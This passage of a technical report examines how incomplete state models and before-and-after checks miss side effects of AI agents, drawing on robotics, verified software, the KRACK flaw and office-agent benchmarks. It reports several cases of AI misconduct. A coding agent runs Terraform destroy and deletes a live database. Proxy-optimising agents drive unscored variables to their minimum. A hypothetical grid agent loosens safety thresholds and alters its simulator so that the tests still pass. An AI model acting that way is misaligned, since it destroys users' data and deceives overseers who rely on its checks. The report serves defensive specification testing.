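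Twenty successes in 20 trials also do not rule out occasional failure. Kim and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval for the success rate that extends down to 80 per cent.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a violation. The colour camera detected a spill almost perfectly once it had happened, capturing 0.962 of the possible information, but it couldn't show whether the bottle was full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger helped determine that.

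Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded the models' predictions just before each spill. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent. They call this a *prediction gap*, because the robot can recognise the failure but can't foresee it. The model with touch gave a probability that low only once.

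An outside checker could easily use the camera here to judge a finished run, since it only needs to see whether there is rice on the table. But this variable is inadequate for an agent that must avoid the spill. Similarly, an office mail log reliably shows that a calendar program notified forty people, but an agent can't consult that entry before it deletes the event.

To compensate for the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues lowered the predicted risk at which the robot has to stop. They set each threshold using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method based on past examples, so that the robot would allow about 12 per cent of spills, provided that later attempts resembled the recorded ones.

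| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk at which the robot may pour | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottle: robot poured | 7 of 50 trials | 7 of 50 trials |
| Empty bottle: robot poured | 9 of 50 trials | 30 of 50 trials |

The two robots were equally safe with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring could do no harm, the camera-only robot poured in 18 per cent of trials and the robot with touch in 60 per cent. Adjusting the threshold can make up for a missing variable, but it causes many false alarms. Similarly, an office agent that can't tell which deletions trigger notices could ask for confirmation before every deletion.

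### Giving a constraint as an image

A specifier can show the agent an example of what to avoid instead of naming a variable. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user give a robot a picture of a forbidden outcome. In the paper's main example, a robot sweeps clutter off a table and must keep it out of one region. The user may later want the clutter in that region and out of another, so the constraint has to be easy to replace.

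The robot encodes the picture the same way it encodes its camera images, and the filter measures how similar the current code is to the picture's code. Agrawal and colleagues trained the filter by treating images from the robot's earlier recordings as possible constraints, so the user can supply a new picture without retraining the filter.

The unmodified codes were a poor guide because the similarity between them often did not match what a user would call similar. This is a form of ontology mismatch. A picture of blocks in the left corner also shows the lighting, the robot's arm and the colours of the blocks, and nothing in it indicates which feature is forbidden. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a further function, called a *projector*, on labelled examples to bring out the features relevant to failure. The labels still depend on the specifier's variables, since somebody must decide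 which differences between two pictures matter.

A calibration step then uses pairs of situations that the user considers alike to set how similar a situation must be to count as forbidden. With 99 such pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, the program picks the threshold that the 90 most similar pairs meet. If new pairs resemble the old ones, the program will recognise a forbidden situation at least 90 per cent of the time.

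This guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The filter decides using a second function, which estimates how close the robot will come to the forbidden situation even if it does its best to avoid it. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to this function and assume that its errors are small. An agent can therefore predict badly even if the mapping from the specifier's category to the agent's is well tested.

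### What a tool's reply leaves open

Office agents usually observe their environment through tool outputs, which can omit a lot. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents in a simulated company system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, many of which change other records without notifying the agent. Leading models consistently failed to predict these changes and violated constraints without detecting the violations.

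*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents E-Ledger, a control program for such agents. In one example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee silently changes the equipment's priority, and company policy then forbids transferring it. An agent whose notes still show the old priority would conclude that the transfer is allowed.

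E-Ledger keeps the agent's expectations separate from its evidence. Before each tool call, the agent writes down which fields it expects to change. Afterwards, a second model updates a record of the state from the tool's reply. This model is told to treat an omitted field as "unknown, not automatically false or unchanged", and the agent is told that a success message does not prove that every requested field was saved. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against company policy. If the record lacks a value the policy depends on, the code can require the agent to look it up first.

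Hidden rules go into a separate store. When something in a run doesn't fit the agent's expectations, a model proposes a rule to explain it and tests the rule in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, early evidence suggested that the system raised the cost of assets above $10,000. Tests below that amount showed that the system changed the cost whenever somebody created an asset, and that a later correction stayed in place. Of 64 such tests, 50 confirmed the proposed rule, 8 led to a revised one and 6 were inconclusive. Gao and colleagues compared the 54 stored facts with the benchmark's actual rules and found 49 fully correct and 5 partly correct.

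They then removed one part of E-Ledger at a time, using the model GLM-5.3-Flash on 20 test tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed without breaking a policy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 15 of 20 |
| Without the store of hidden rules | 8 of 20 |
| Without the record of the current state | 13 of 20 |
| Without the policy check in code | 14 of 20 |

The store of hidden rules mattered most. Another method, which learned only from changes visible in the tools' outputs, completed 9 of the 20 tasks safely with the same model. With only 20 tasks, the difference between 13 and 14 means little, but the drop from 15 to 8 is harder to attribute to chance.

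Such a record holds what the agent had reason to believe, so a before-and-after checker should not use it as the post-state, even if it is carefully kept. The record is still useful for explaining a failure. If the agent expected no notices and the mail server sent forty, a reviewer can tell from the difference that the agent lacked a rule about notices.

### Testing a mapping

The following checks apply to each variable that the agent must predict, obey or report. For a variable that only an outside program reads, the first two are enough.

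1. *Trace the source.* Find out where each value comes from. If the agent wrote the log or the summary, look for a record that it can't edit.
2. *Try the borderline cases.* Apply the specifier's rule to an archived meeting, a contractor and a mailing list that includes one client. Give the variable a separate value for "unknown".
3. *Compare categories.* Ask the agent to sort the same cases, then give it tasks in which the sorting affects what it does. It may describe the rule correctly and still email the wrong person.
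4. *Change one fact at a time.* Replace a colleague with a client and leave everything else alone. The agent's answer should change. Then change something irrelevant, such as the guest's name, and check that the answer stays the same.
5. *Hide the evidence.* Include runs in which the usual records mislead, such as run D, and establish the truth in another way, for example with a mailbox that the tester owns.
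6. *Test foresight separately.* Ask the agent before a deletion who will receive a notice, and compare its answer with the mail log afterwards.
7. *Test the response.* When the agent recognises a danger, check that its next action reduces it.
8. *Count errors on safe and unsafe cases separately.* Report how many harmful actions the agent allowed and how many harmless ones it refused.
9. *Repeat the tests after an update.* A new language model may sort guests differently, and a new version of the calendar program may add a state that the old variables don't distinguish.

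## How an omitted variable becomes a side effect

Omitting a variable from a state model does damage only if something changes that variable to a bad value while the modelled variables stay acceptable. The reviewer's first specification left out email, yet run A passed it and leaked nothing. In run B, the agent caused the damage by sending an email. The cause can be harder to see when another program reacts to the agent's changes, when a safety proof relies on an assumption about the omitted variable, or when an agent raises its score by making that variable worse.

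### Indirect effects

An action's description usually covers only what the action changes directly. In AI research on reasoning about actions, the *ramification problem* is the problem of handling indirect effects, which follow from general laws about the environment. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of someone flipping a light switch. The only direct effect is the switch's new position. But the light goes out, someone in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm.

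The law of inertia, under which anything the description doesn't mention stays the same, would wrongly leave the light on.

Thielscher's main example is a circuit with a battery, two switches and a lamp. It obeys the law

switch 1 closed and switch 2 closed ⇔ lamp on.

Suppose switch 2 is already closed and somebody closes switch 1. If nothing else changes, the new state breaks the law. Turning the lamp on would satisfy the law again, but so would opening switch 2, and the law alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Thielscher therefore adds *causal relationships*, such as "closing switch 1 causes the lamp to light if switch 2 is closed". A program can then predict the result of an action as follows:

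1. Make the direct changes and leave everything else as it was.
2. If the result breaks a law, find a causal relationship whose cause is among the changes so far and whose condition holds. Apply its effect.
3. Repeat step 2 until the state satisfies every law.

An author could instead list every indirect effect in the action's description, but the descriptions multiply quickly. If one switch belongs to n circuits, each with its own second switch and lamp, the author needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions of flipping it. For ten circuits, that is 2,048 descriptions, while 40 causal relationships, four per lamp, cover the same behaviour.

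In the office, suppose the room booking for the 12 March planning meeting runs until 14:00, because a client lunch at noon uses the same room. Two automatic rules apply:

- Deleting an event causes the release of its room, if it has one.
- Releasing a room causes the cancellation of any food ordered for it.

The agent deletes the planning meeting as requested. The lunch stays on the calendar at its original time, which satisfies a specification that covers only titles and times, but the clients arrive to find no room and no food. The agent's record of tool calls contains only the deletion. To find the missing variables, the reviewer has to trace each tool's direct effects through the company's automatic rules and check at each step whether the change could lead to one of the listed losses.

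The conditions in these rules matter as much as the effects. If a tester tries the circuit only while switch 2 is open, closing switch 1 will appear to do nothing else. Similarly, a tester using a calendar without room bookings would never see the cancelled lunch.

Indirect effects also make it harder to choose when to record the post-state. Thielscher suggests that one state transition should include everything that happens until someone can intervene. If the catering program runs once an hour, a snapshot taken as soon as the agent stops would still show the food order, so the check would pass even if the state model included food orders. The reviewer could wait for the automatic processes to finish, but after a longer wait the snapshot would include more changes made by other people.

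### Agents with incomplete models

The model an agent uses to choose its actions can omit variables, just as a specification can. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes how an agent can cause side effects while pursuing a goal that its user fully supports. In the paper's example, a self-driving car yields to pedestrians and follows traffic rules, but drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes people nearby. If the car's model includes travel time but not splashes, driving this way is optimal under that model.

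They give three reasons why an agent may not know about a side effect in advance, and each suggests a different step for a reviewer.

| Why the agent doesn't know | Example | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects are hard to foresee | Nobody thought about puddles | Start from losses, as in the hazard analysis |
| The agent works in a different setting from the one in which its designers tested it | A robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor in South Korea | Repeat the analysis for each new workplace |
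| People have different preferences | One client welcomes a short explanation and another finds it intrusive | Ask the people affected |

The vacuum cleaner's problem became known only after people in Asia began using it. A list of variables that is adequate in one office can therefore be inadequate in another, even for the same agent and task.

An incomplete model can also make an agent too cautious. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move, because the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward could startle the birds. The developers later added this information.

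Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by several properties, including severity, frequency and whether they prevent the agent from finishing its task. Side effects that prevent completion are relatively easy to identify because the task fails. The others are difficult to identify when designing the agent, and a check on the task alone will miss them.

Side effects also differ in whether the agent can observe them. A robot may see a scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds, which resembles a specification that records a variable but doesn't constrain it. It may also fail to observe the effect at all, like the robot whose colour camera couldn't show how hot the wax was. Feedback from users can correct the first problem, but the second may require a new sensor or a new source of data.

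Some side effects are also unavoidable. If every road to the destination has puddles, a specification that forbids splashing rejects every arrival. Even after adding the missing variable, the specification writer has to ask the user how much of the side effect is acceptable to decide how φ should constrain it.

### Proofs about verified software

A proof covers untested runs, but it too is limited to the variables in its model. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with computer-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several servers and has to keep the copies consistent when messages go missing or a server crashes.

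The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They also spent more than eight months looking for errors in how the systems implemented their protocols, the rules for keeping copies consistent, and found none. Unverified systems often have such errors, so the proofs had helped a good deal.

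The shim-layer bugs arose because the proofs relied on assumptions that the real environment did not satisfy.

| System | What went wrong | What the proof assumed or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces | One read returns the whole request |
| Chapar | A client saw an effect but not its cause after the network duplicated a message | The network is reliable |
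| Verdi | A server lost data when it crashed while replacing a saved copy | A series of disk operations finishes completely |
| Verdi | A server crashed while helping another that was more than 500,000 requests behind | Stack memory had no variable |

The last case is the closest to run B. The faulty function came from verified code and correctly calculated the list of missing requests. But it used more stack memory as the list grew, and the proof didn't represent that memory. The resulting crash could spread from server to server and bring down the whole system, even though the system was designed to keep working when servers failed.

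One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, which detects duplicate requests to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that applications could remove duplicates themselves. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such systems to handle duplicates.

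These numbers come from three research prototypes, so they don't show how common such bugs are in verified software generally. But they are good evidence about where to look for them, because all 16 bugs were in or near parts that the proofs assumed were correct.

### The Wi-Fi key that devices could install twice

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for protecting Wi-Fi connections. A device and a router exchange four messages to agree on a secret key, then use it to encrypt data. Each encrypted message also needs a number that they never reuse with the same key.

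In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a serious weakness in WPA2, even though researchers had proved both of its parts secure. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a 2005 analysis had shown that the key exchange produces a strong secret key. Other proofs had shown that the encryption is highly secure as long as the numbers it uses never repeat.

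The weakness involved the difference between deriving a key and installing it, which the proofs about the exchange had left out. A device *derives* a key when it calculates it, and *installs* the key when it starts using it for encryption. Installing a key also resets the number that goes with each message. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the proofs "do not model when a negotiated key should be installed". A device could therefore install the same key twice and repeat message numbers without contradicting the proofs.

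The argument for security needed three statements:

1. The exchange produces a secret key.
2. Numbers never repeat under the same key.
3. If the key is secret and its numbers never repeat, the messages stay secret.

Researchers had proved the first and third, but the second was false. With a history variable that counted how often a device had installed each key, an analyst could have stated and checked a requirement that no device installs a key twice.

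In *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the verification company Galois defends the earlier proofs, pointing out that the discovery did not invalidate them and that their scope was deliberately limited. It blames sweeping summaries such as "we have proved this protocol secure", which lead readers to assume that a proof covers more than it does. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also means that someone has to be responsible for checking that the separate proofs fit together.

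Repairing the omission was harder than noticing it. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that neither was sufficient. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the problem. It treats deriving and installing a key as separate events, and includes a power-saving mode that seems unrelated to security but interacts with the keys. They used the model to prove that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret. Their result suggests that an author who adds a forgotten variable should also look for other mechanisms that can change it.

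### A verified compression program

The same pattern appears in software that AI agents have written and verified. Lean (2026), in slides about the programming language of that name, describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved the new code correct. The result is called lean-zip. One of its main theorems says that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data:

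decompress(compress(data)) = data,

provided that the data is within a size limit.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation from lean-zip's code so that another AI agent wouldn't know anyone had verified it, then gave the agent the code. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code.

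It did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. This part used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. For extremely large requests, the runtime miscalculated how much memory to set aside, so the program could write outside that space.

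On its own, the theorem also doesn't require the program to make data smaller, which is the purpose of compression. Two functions that copied their input would satisfy the theorem, because it has no variable for the size of the compressed data. A user who wanted smaller files would need to add that variable and a requirement about it.

### An agent that deleted a live database

An agent can make the same mistake when it treats a partial record of the environment as complete. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how the coding agent Claude Code deleted the live system behind an online course platform in February 2026. The system's database held two and a half years of homework, projects and other course records.

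Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. It keeps a *state file* listing the resources it manages, and creates or deletes resources where this file differs from the desired configuration. The state file is therefore a state model, and anything missing from it is unmodelled state. The incident had two stages.

| What happened | What the state file covered | Result |
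|---|---|---|
| Grigorev asked the agent to set up a new website from a new computer, but the state file was still on the old one | Nothing that already existed | Terraform began creating duplicates of existing resources |
| While deleting the duplicates, the agent unpacked an archive from the old computer, and the old state file replaced the current one | The live course platform | The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted the platform |

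Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates, but a missing state file would not have led Terraform to delete the live platform, because Terraform deletes only what the file lists. The deletion required the old file, which listed the platform correctly. That file did not record which resources the agent had created that evening or which ones people were relying on.

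After the command, the state file would have matched the cloud, since Terraform had deleted the resources the file listed. A check that only compared the two would therefore have passed. To detect the loss, a checking program would have needed a list of resources taken directly from the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), before the work began. φ could then require everything on that list to still exist.

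Grigorev expected to restore the database from its automatic backups, but deleting the database had indirectly removed those from the account too. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev's control panel didn't show, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that the test system and the live system shared a state file, so one command could delete both.

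Grigorev takes responsibility for the loss. The agent had advised keeping the new website's infrastructure separate, but Grigorev rejected the advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Afterwards, Grigorev set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, turned on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. These measures prevent some losses, whereas a before-and-after check could only have reported this one after it happened.

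### How optimisation uses up what a score leaves out

So far, omitted variables have changed by accident. An agent that tries to maximise a score will change them systematically if doing so frees resources for the variables that count towards the score.

Suppose an agent allocates 12 hours of technicians' time each day among answering calls, repairing faults and doing routine maintenance. Each activity's value to the company is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it, so doubling the hours always adds the same amount of value. If a, b and c are the hours for calls, repairs and maintenance, the true value is ln a + ln b + ln c. But the agent's score is only ln a + ln b, because nobody included maintenance in it.

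| Calls | Repairs | Maintenance | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first, moving time away from maintenance is good for the company. The best allocation gives each activity four hours and has a true value of 3 ln 4, or about 4.16. Beyond that point the agent's score keeps rising, but the true value falls, reaching about −1.02 when maintenance gets only 0.01 hours. Every row satisfies a before-and-after specification that requires time for calls and repairs not to fall, whichever earlier row is used as the pre-state.

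*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about this situation. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as the three activities, and always prefers more of each. A robot maximises a *proxy*, a score that depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase at once, and each has a minimum value.

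Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. This holds because, if maintenance were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by moving a little time from maintenance to calls, so it would not have settled.

Reaching the minimum isn't necessarily disastrous, so the second theorem asks when the person's losses can become arbitrarily large. It has two conditions:

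- *Compactness.* For every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- *A low enough minimum.* At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

If the first condition holds, then for every u and every incomplete proxy of this kind, each omitted attribute has a threshold. When the attribute's minimum is below that threshold, optimisation eventually reduces the true value to u or less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee fails without compactness.

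The technicians' schedule satisfies the first condition if we measure each activity by the logarithm of its hours, which can fall without limit as the hours approach zero. For the company to be no worse off than at the start, when the value was 3.47, the threshold is about 1.07 hours of maintenance a day. If a contract guarantees two hours, the agent prefers an allocation of 5, 5 and 2. This raises the value to 3.91, so the company gains from using the score even though it is still incomplete.

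The theorem also doesn't apply if every hour has the same value wherever it is allocated. The total is then 12 for any full allocation, so the agent can move hours without reducing it.

The theorem is less worrying for office agents under a before-and-after check, for two reasons. First, it assumes that a higher proxy score is always better, whereas a check only passes or fails. An agent with no other goal can satisfy "calls and repairs did not fall" by leaving the schedule alone. The pressure to sacrifice unlisted variables appears when the agent also has a score to maximise, or when a company trains many versions and keeps those that score highest. Second, the theorem requires a trade-off between listed and unlisted variables. An agent cancelling a meeting gains nothing by leaking a ticket, so Run B is better explained as a mistake than as optimisation.

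### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the agent to hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. If the proxy equals the person's true value with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy score is an equal gain in true value. For the technicians, this means keeping maintenance at eight hours. The agent can't do damage, but it can't improve anything either, because calls and repairs already split the remaining four hours equally.

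A requirement to avoid side effects is a frame condition over variables that nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A closed-world rule provides only part of this protection because it doesn't cover unrecorded variables.

Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy regularly, using the *sensitivity* of each attribute. This is roughly how much the person gains from spending one more unit of resources on it. An extra hour on an activity that already has x hours is worth about 1/x, so the sensitivities start at 1/2 for calls, 1/2 for repairs and 1/8 for maintenance. A proxy with the two most sensitive attributes, calls and repairs, works at first because moving time to them from maintenance raises the true value. Once each activity has four hours, all three sensitivities are 1/4,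 and the person should stop the agent or change the proxy.

For this to work, the robot must not waste resources. A robot that could sacrifice any amount of maintenance for a tiny gain in calls would be safe only if someone switched it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to notice and respond.

The third remedy combines the other two. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps everything else constant.

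| Round | Held constant | Calls, repairs, maintenance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2, 2, 8 | 3.47 |
| 1 | Repairs | 5, 2, 5 | 3.91 |
| 2 | Calls | 5, 3.5, 3.5 | 4.11 |
| 3 | Maintenance | 4.25, 4.25, 3.5 | 4.15 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible outcome, which here is 4.16.

However, the person has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those outside the current proxy. A manager who has never thought about maintenance wouldn't know that its sensitivity was rising, so these remedies only help someone who knows what matters but can't put it all into one score.

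### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, as a before-and-after specification does. Let r* be the designer's true values and r̂ the objective that the agent receives. Their lower bound has the form

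I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p.

The left side is the number of bits the objective contains about the true values. D measures the gap between the performance that counts as safe and the performance of an agent that optimises an arbitrary goal. The probability p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome chosen in advance.

For example, suppose D is 4 bits and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The objective must then contain at least four million bits. A designer can't describe only one safe outcome, because the agent probably couldn't reach it, so the objective has to identify enough safe alternatives.

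In this theory, an agent is dangerous because it is competent. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. A random agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the score and make a large blackout more likely.

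The bound assumes that the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. But a single rule in a specification, such as "no ticket text reaches an outside address", usually determines the values of a vast number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version for groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that the bound stays high because similar outcomes are about equally achievable. That may be true of an agent with great power over a complicated environment, but it is doubtful for an office agent, which can almost always reach the large group of outcomes in which nobody sends an email. For that group p is close to 1, so the bound is only about D bits.

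They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Even if the objective can contain only a little information, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than an agent with no information. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it, so a company would still need to test how hard it can optimise before results get worse.

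### When an omission is harmless

All specifications omit something, so incompleteness alone can't make one unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about much larger dangers, noting that whether a system benefits from gaining resources or avoiding shutdown depends on the system and its constraints.

Let R be the set of runs possible given the task, the environment and the agent's available actions. Omitting a variable from a before-and-after specification φ is harmless if no run in R both passes φ and ends with that variable at an unacceptable value. The same specification can therefore be adequate for one agent and inadequate for another. If the office agent can't send email and the calendar program sends nothing automatically, R doesn't include run B, so a specification without an email variable can't wrongly accept that run.

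Any one of the following conditions is enough to make an omission harmless.

| Condition | Office example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would mind any value the variable could take | The colour of an event on the calendar | Staff start using red to mark confidential meetings |
| The agent can't change the variable, directly or indirectly | The outbox, for an agent without email or automatic notices | An administrator turns on cancellation notices |
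| Acceptable values of the modelled variables guarantee an acceptable value | A room's booking, if the calendar program keeps it identical to the event's time | The company moves room bookings to a separate program |
| Something else keeps the variable within acceptable limits | Maintenance time, if a contract guarantees two hours a day | The contract ends |

A variable that usually follows the modelled ones may not satisfy the third condition, because the relationship has to hold for everything the agent might do, including actions that nobody took when people did the job. The Wi-Fi proofs depended on such a relationship between a secret key and numbers that were supposed never to repeat, and it turned out not to hold.

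If none of these conditions applies, harm is possible but may still be rare. In SABench, about 4 per cent of the runs that satisfied a clear request also contained an unauthorised write. A company might accept rare changes to the unread markers on emails but not rare leaks to clients. This judgement about risk should take into account whether anyone will train the agent to score better on the same check.

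Authors also have to consider omissions together. It may be harmless to omit the text of event descriptions while the calendar is private, or the sharing settings while the descriptions contain nothing sensitive. But an agent that can change both can copy ticket text into a description and then make the calendar public. For each omitted variable, authors can record the condition that makes the omission harmless and what that condition depends on. Reviewers then know which entries to reconsider when the company gives the agent a new tool or adds an automatic rule.

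## Testing a variable list for gaps and repairing it

An author can record why an omission is harmless only if they have noticed it. Testing can expose some of the omissions they missed. The least demanding tests use stored data, while the most demanding take up the time of everyone the agent might affect.

### Altering the recorded values

For the first test, the reviewer takes a stored post-state they know is acceptable, changes only one recorded value and runs the check again. If the run still satisfies φ, either the new value is also acceptable or φ doesn't constrain that variable.

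This idea comes from model checking, in which a program searches all the states a design can reach for violations of a specification. If it finds one, it shows the engineer the steps that led there. In 2001, most tools stopped if they found none. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, wanted engineers to remain suspicious at that point, because the designer often writes the specification too and is likely to overlook the same behaviour in both. Their method flips the value of one yes-or-no signal in one state of the design and checks the specification again. The state is *covered* for that signal if the altered design fails. If it still passes, the specification would not catch an error in that signal in that state.

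The method flips only signals that the design controls. An office reviewer should likewise flip only variables that the agent controls, which excludes whether a guest accepts an invitation. Chockler and colleagues also note that low coverage can mean that the specification is incomplete or that the design has redundant parts. In a variable list, the equivalent of a redundant part is a recorded variable that is irrelevant to every listed loss.

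In an invented example, a user asks the agent to cancel the planning meeting on 12 March and notify every invitee. The reviewer makes 40 alterations to the post-state of a correct run, one at a time, each resembling something an agent might do. φ rejects 31 of them, such as moving the budget review or adding an email with ticket text. The reviewer must then explain why φ accepts the other nine.

| Alteration that φ accepts | Number | Explanation | Next step |
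|---|---|---|---|
| A timestamp on the planning series changes | 2 | The ignore list allows it in rows that the agent may change | None |
| A guest's reply becomes "accepted" | 1 | Guests control their own replies | Check that φ rejects a reply entered by the agent |
| Another meeting's attendees change | 3 | φ constrains only the titles and times of other meetings | Add a condition |
| The calendar becomes public | 1 | φ doesn't mention the sharing setting | Add a condition |
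| One of the two records of a delivered notice disappears | 2 | φ accepts either the mail log or the mailbox as proof | Remove both records at once |

Four of the nine alterations that φ accepted reveal real gaps. Once the reviewer has closed them, φ rejects 35 of the 40 alterations. It should not reject all 40, because it would then reject a run whenever a guest replied. The score also depends on which alterations the reviewer chose, so two specifications are comparable only if they were tested on the same alterations.

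The last row shows a weakness of changing one value at a time. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes several requests that together satisfy a property. Switching off any one of them leaves the property true, so each looks uncovered even though it plays a role. Testing every pair of the 40 alterations would take 780 checks, but a reviewer can avoid most of them by pairing only values that φ joins with "or".

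Two further checks take little effort. The reviewer can alter the pre-state, for example by making a colleague the organiser of the planning meeting, and φ should then reject the meeting's deletion. The reviewer can also run each condition in φ separately. A condition that rejects none of the alterations may be trivially true. For example, "every outside guest receives a notice" is true whenever a meeting has no outside guests. Researchers are still building tools for this kind of analysis, such as *ProofPulse* (2026), which examines proof coverage in the verification language Dafny.

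This test can't find a missing variable, because there is no recorded value to alter. A specification without email could reject all 40 alterations and still pass run B.

### Recording more than the specification uses

To find a missing variable, the reviewer needs data from outside the state model. In a test copy of the office, a program can record all files and database tables, outgoing messages, network connections and charges to the company's accounts. Most of this will never belong in the specification. Let W be the set of all changes recorded during a run, W₀ the changes that also occur when the agent does nothing, and E the changes that φ explicitly allows. The reviewer examines what is left:

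W \ (W₀ ∪ E).

After a correct-looking cancellation of the planning meeting, the remainder might contain these changes.

| Unexplained change | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two emails to outside guests | The calendar program sends notices automatically | Add a variable for notices |
| A €60 cancellation fee | An automatic rule cancelled the catering | Add a variable for charges |
| A connection to an unfamiliar website | The agent looked up public holidays | Record the address and the data sent |
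| A new temporary file | The agent saved its notes | Check whether others can read it |

A do-nothing run can be recorded with the agent's program switched off or on. With it off, the recording shows what colleagues and automatic processes do. With it on and given a trivial task, such as replying "OK", the recording also shows login records, temporary files and charges for the language model. The reviewer should read these additional entries once before subtracting them. If the program uploaded the user's contact list every time it started, the upload would appear in every run of this second kind, and subtracting it would hide a leak.

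One do-nothing run is rarely enough. If a background process runs during one period in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten do-nothing runs will all miss it. The reviewer might then blame the agent for a change the process made. Subtracting background changes too broadly can hide changes the agent made, as a broad ignore list does. The reviewer should therefore treat two changes as the same only if they match in detail, including the sender, recipient and contents.

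Snapshots show much more about the agent's own computer than about the services it uses. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the state of an agent's environment so that a user or the agent can return to it after a mistake. The system handles local and remote state differently.

| | Local state | Remote state |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Files and running processes in the agent's sandbox, an isolated part of the computer | Services that the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol |
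| What Planarian saves | A copy | The current position in a log of calls, with an action to undo each call |
| What a reviewer could find | Any changed file, even if no tool call mentioned it | Changes that the logged calls are known to make |

To save a state, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, copies it and notes the position in the log. It needs the log because customers can't copy the state of most remote services. Before a call changes a database, Planarian saves the old values of the affected rows. To return to a saved state, it undoes the later calls in reverse order.

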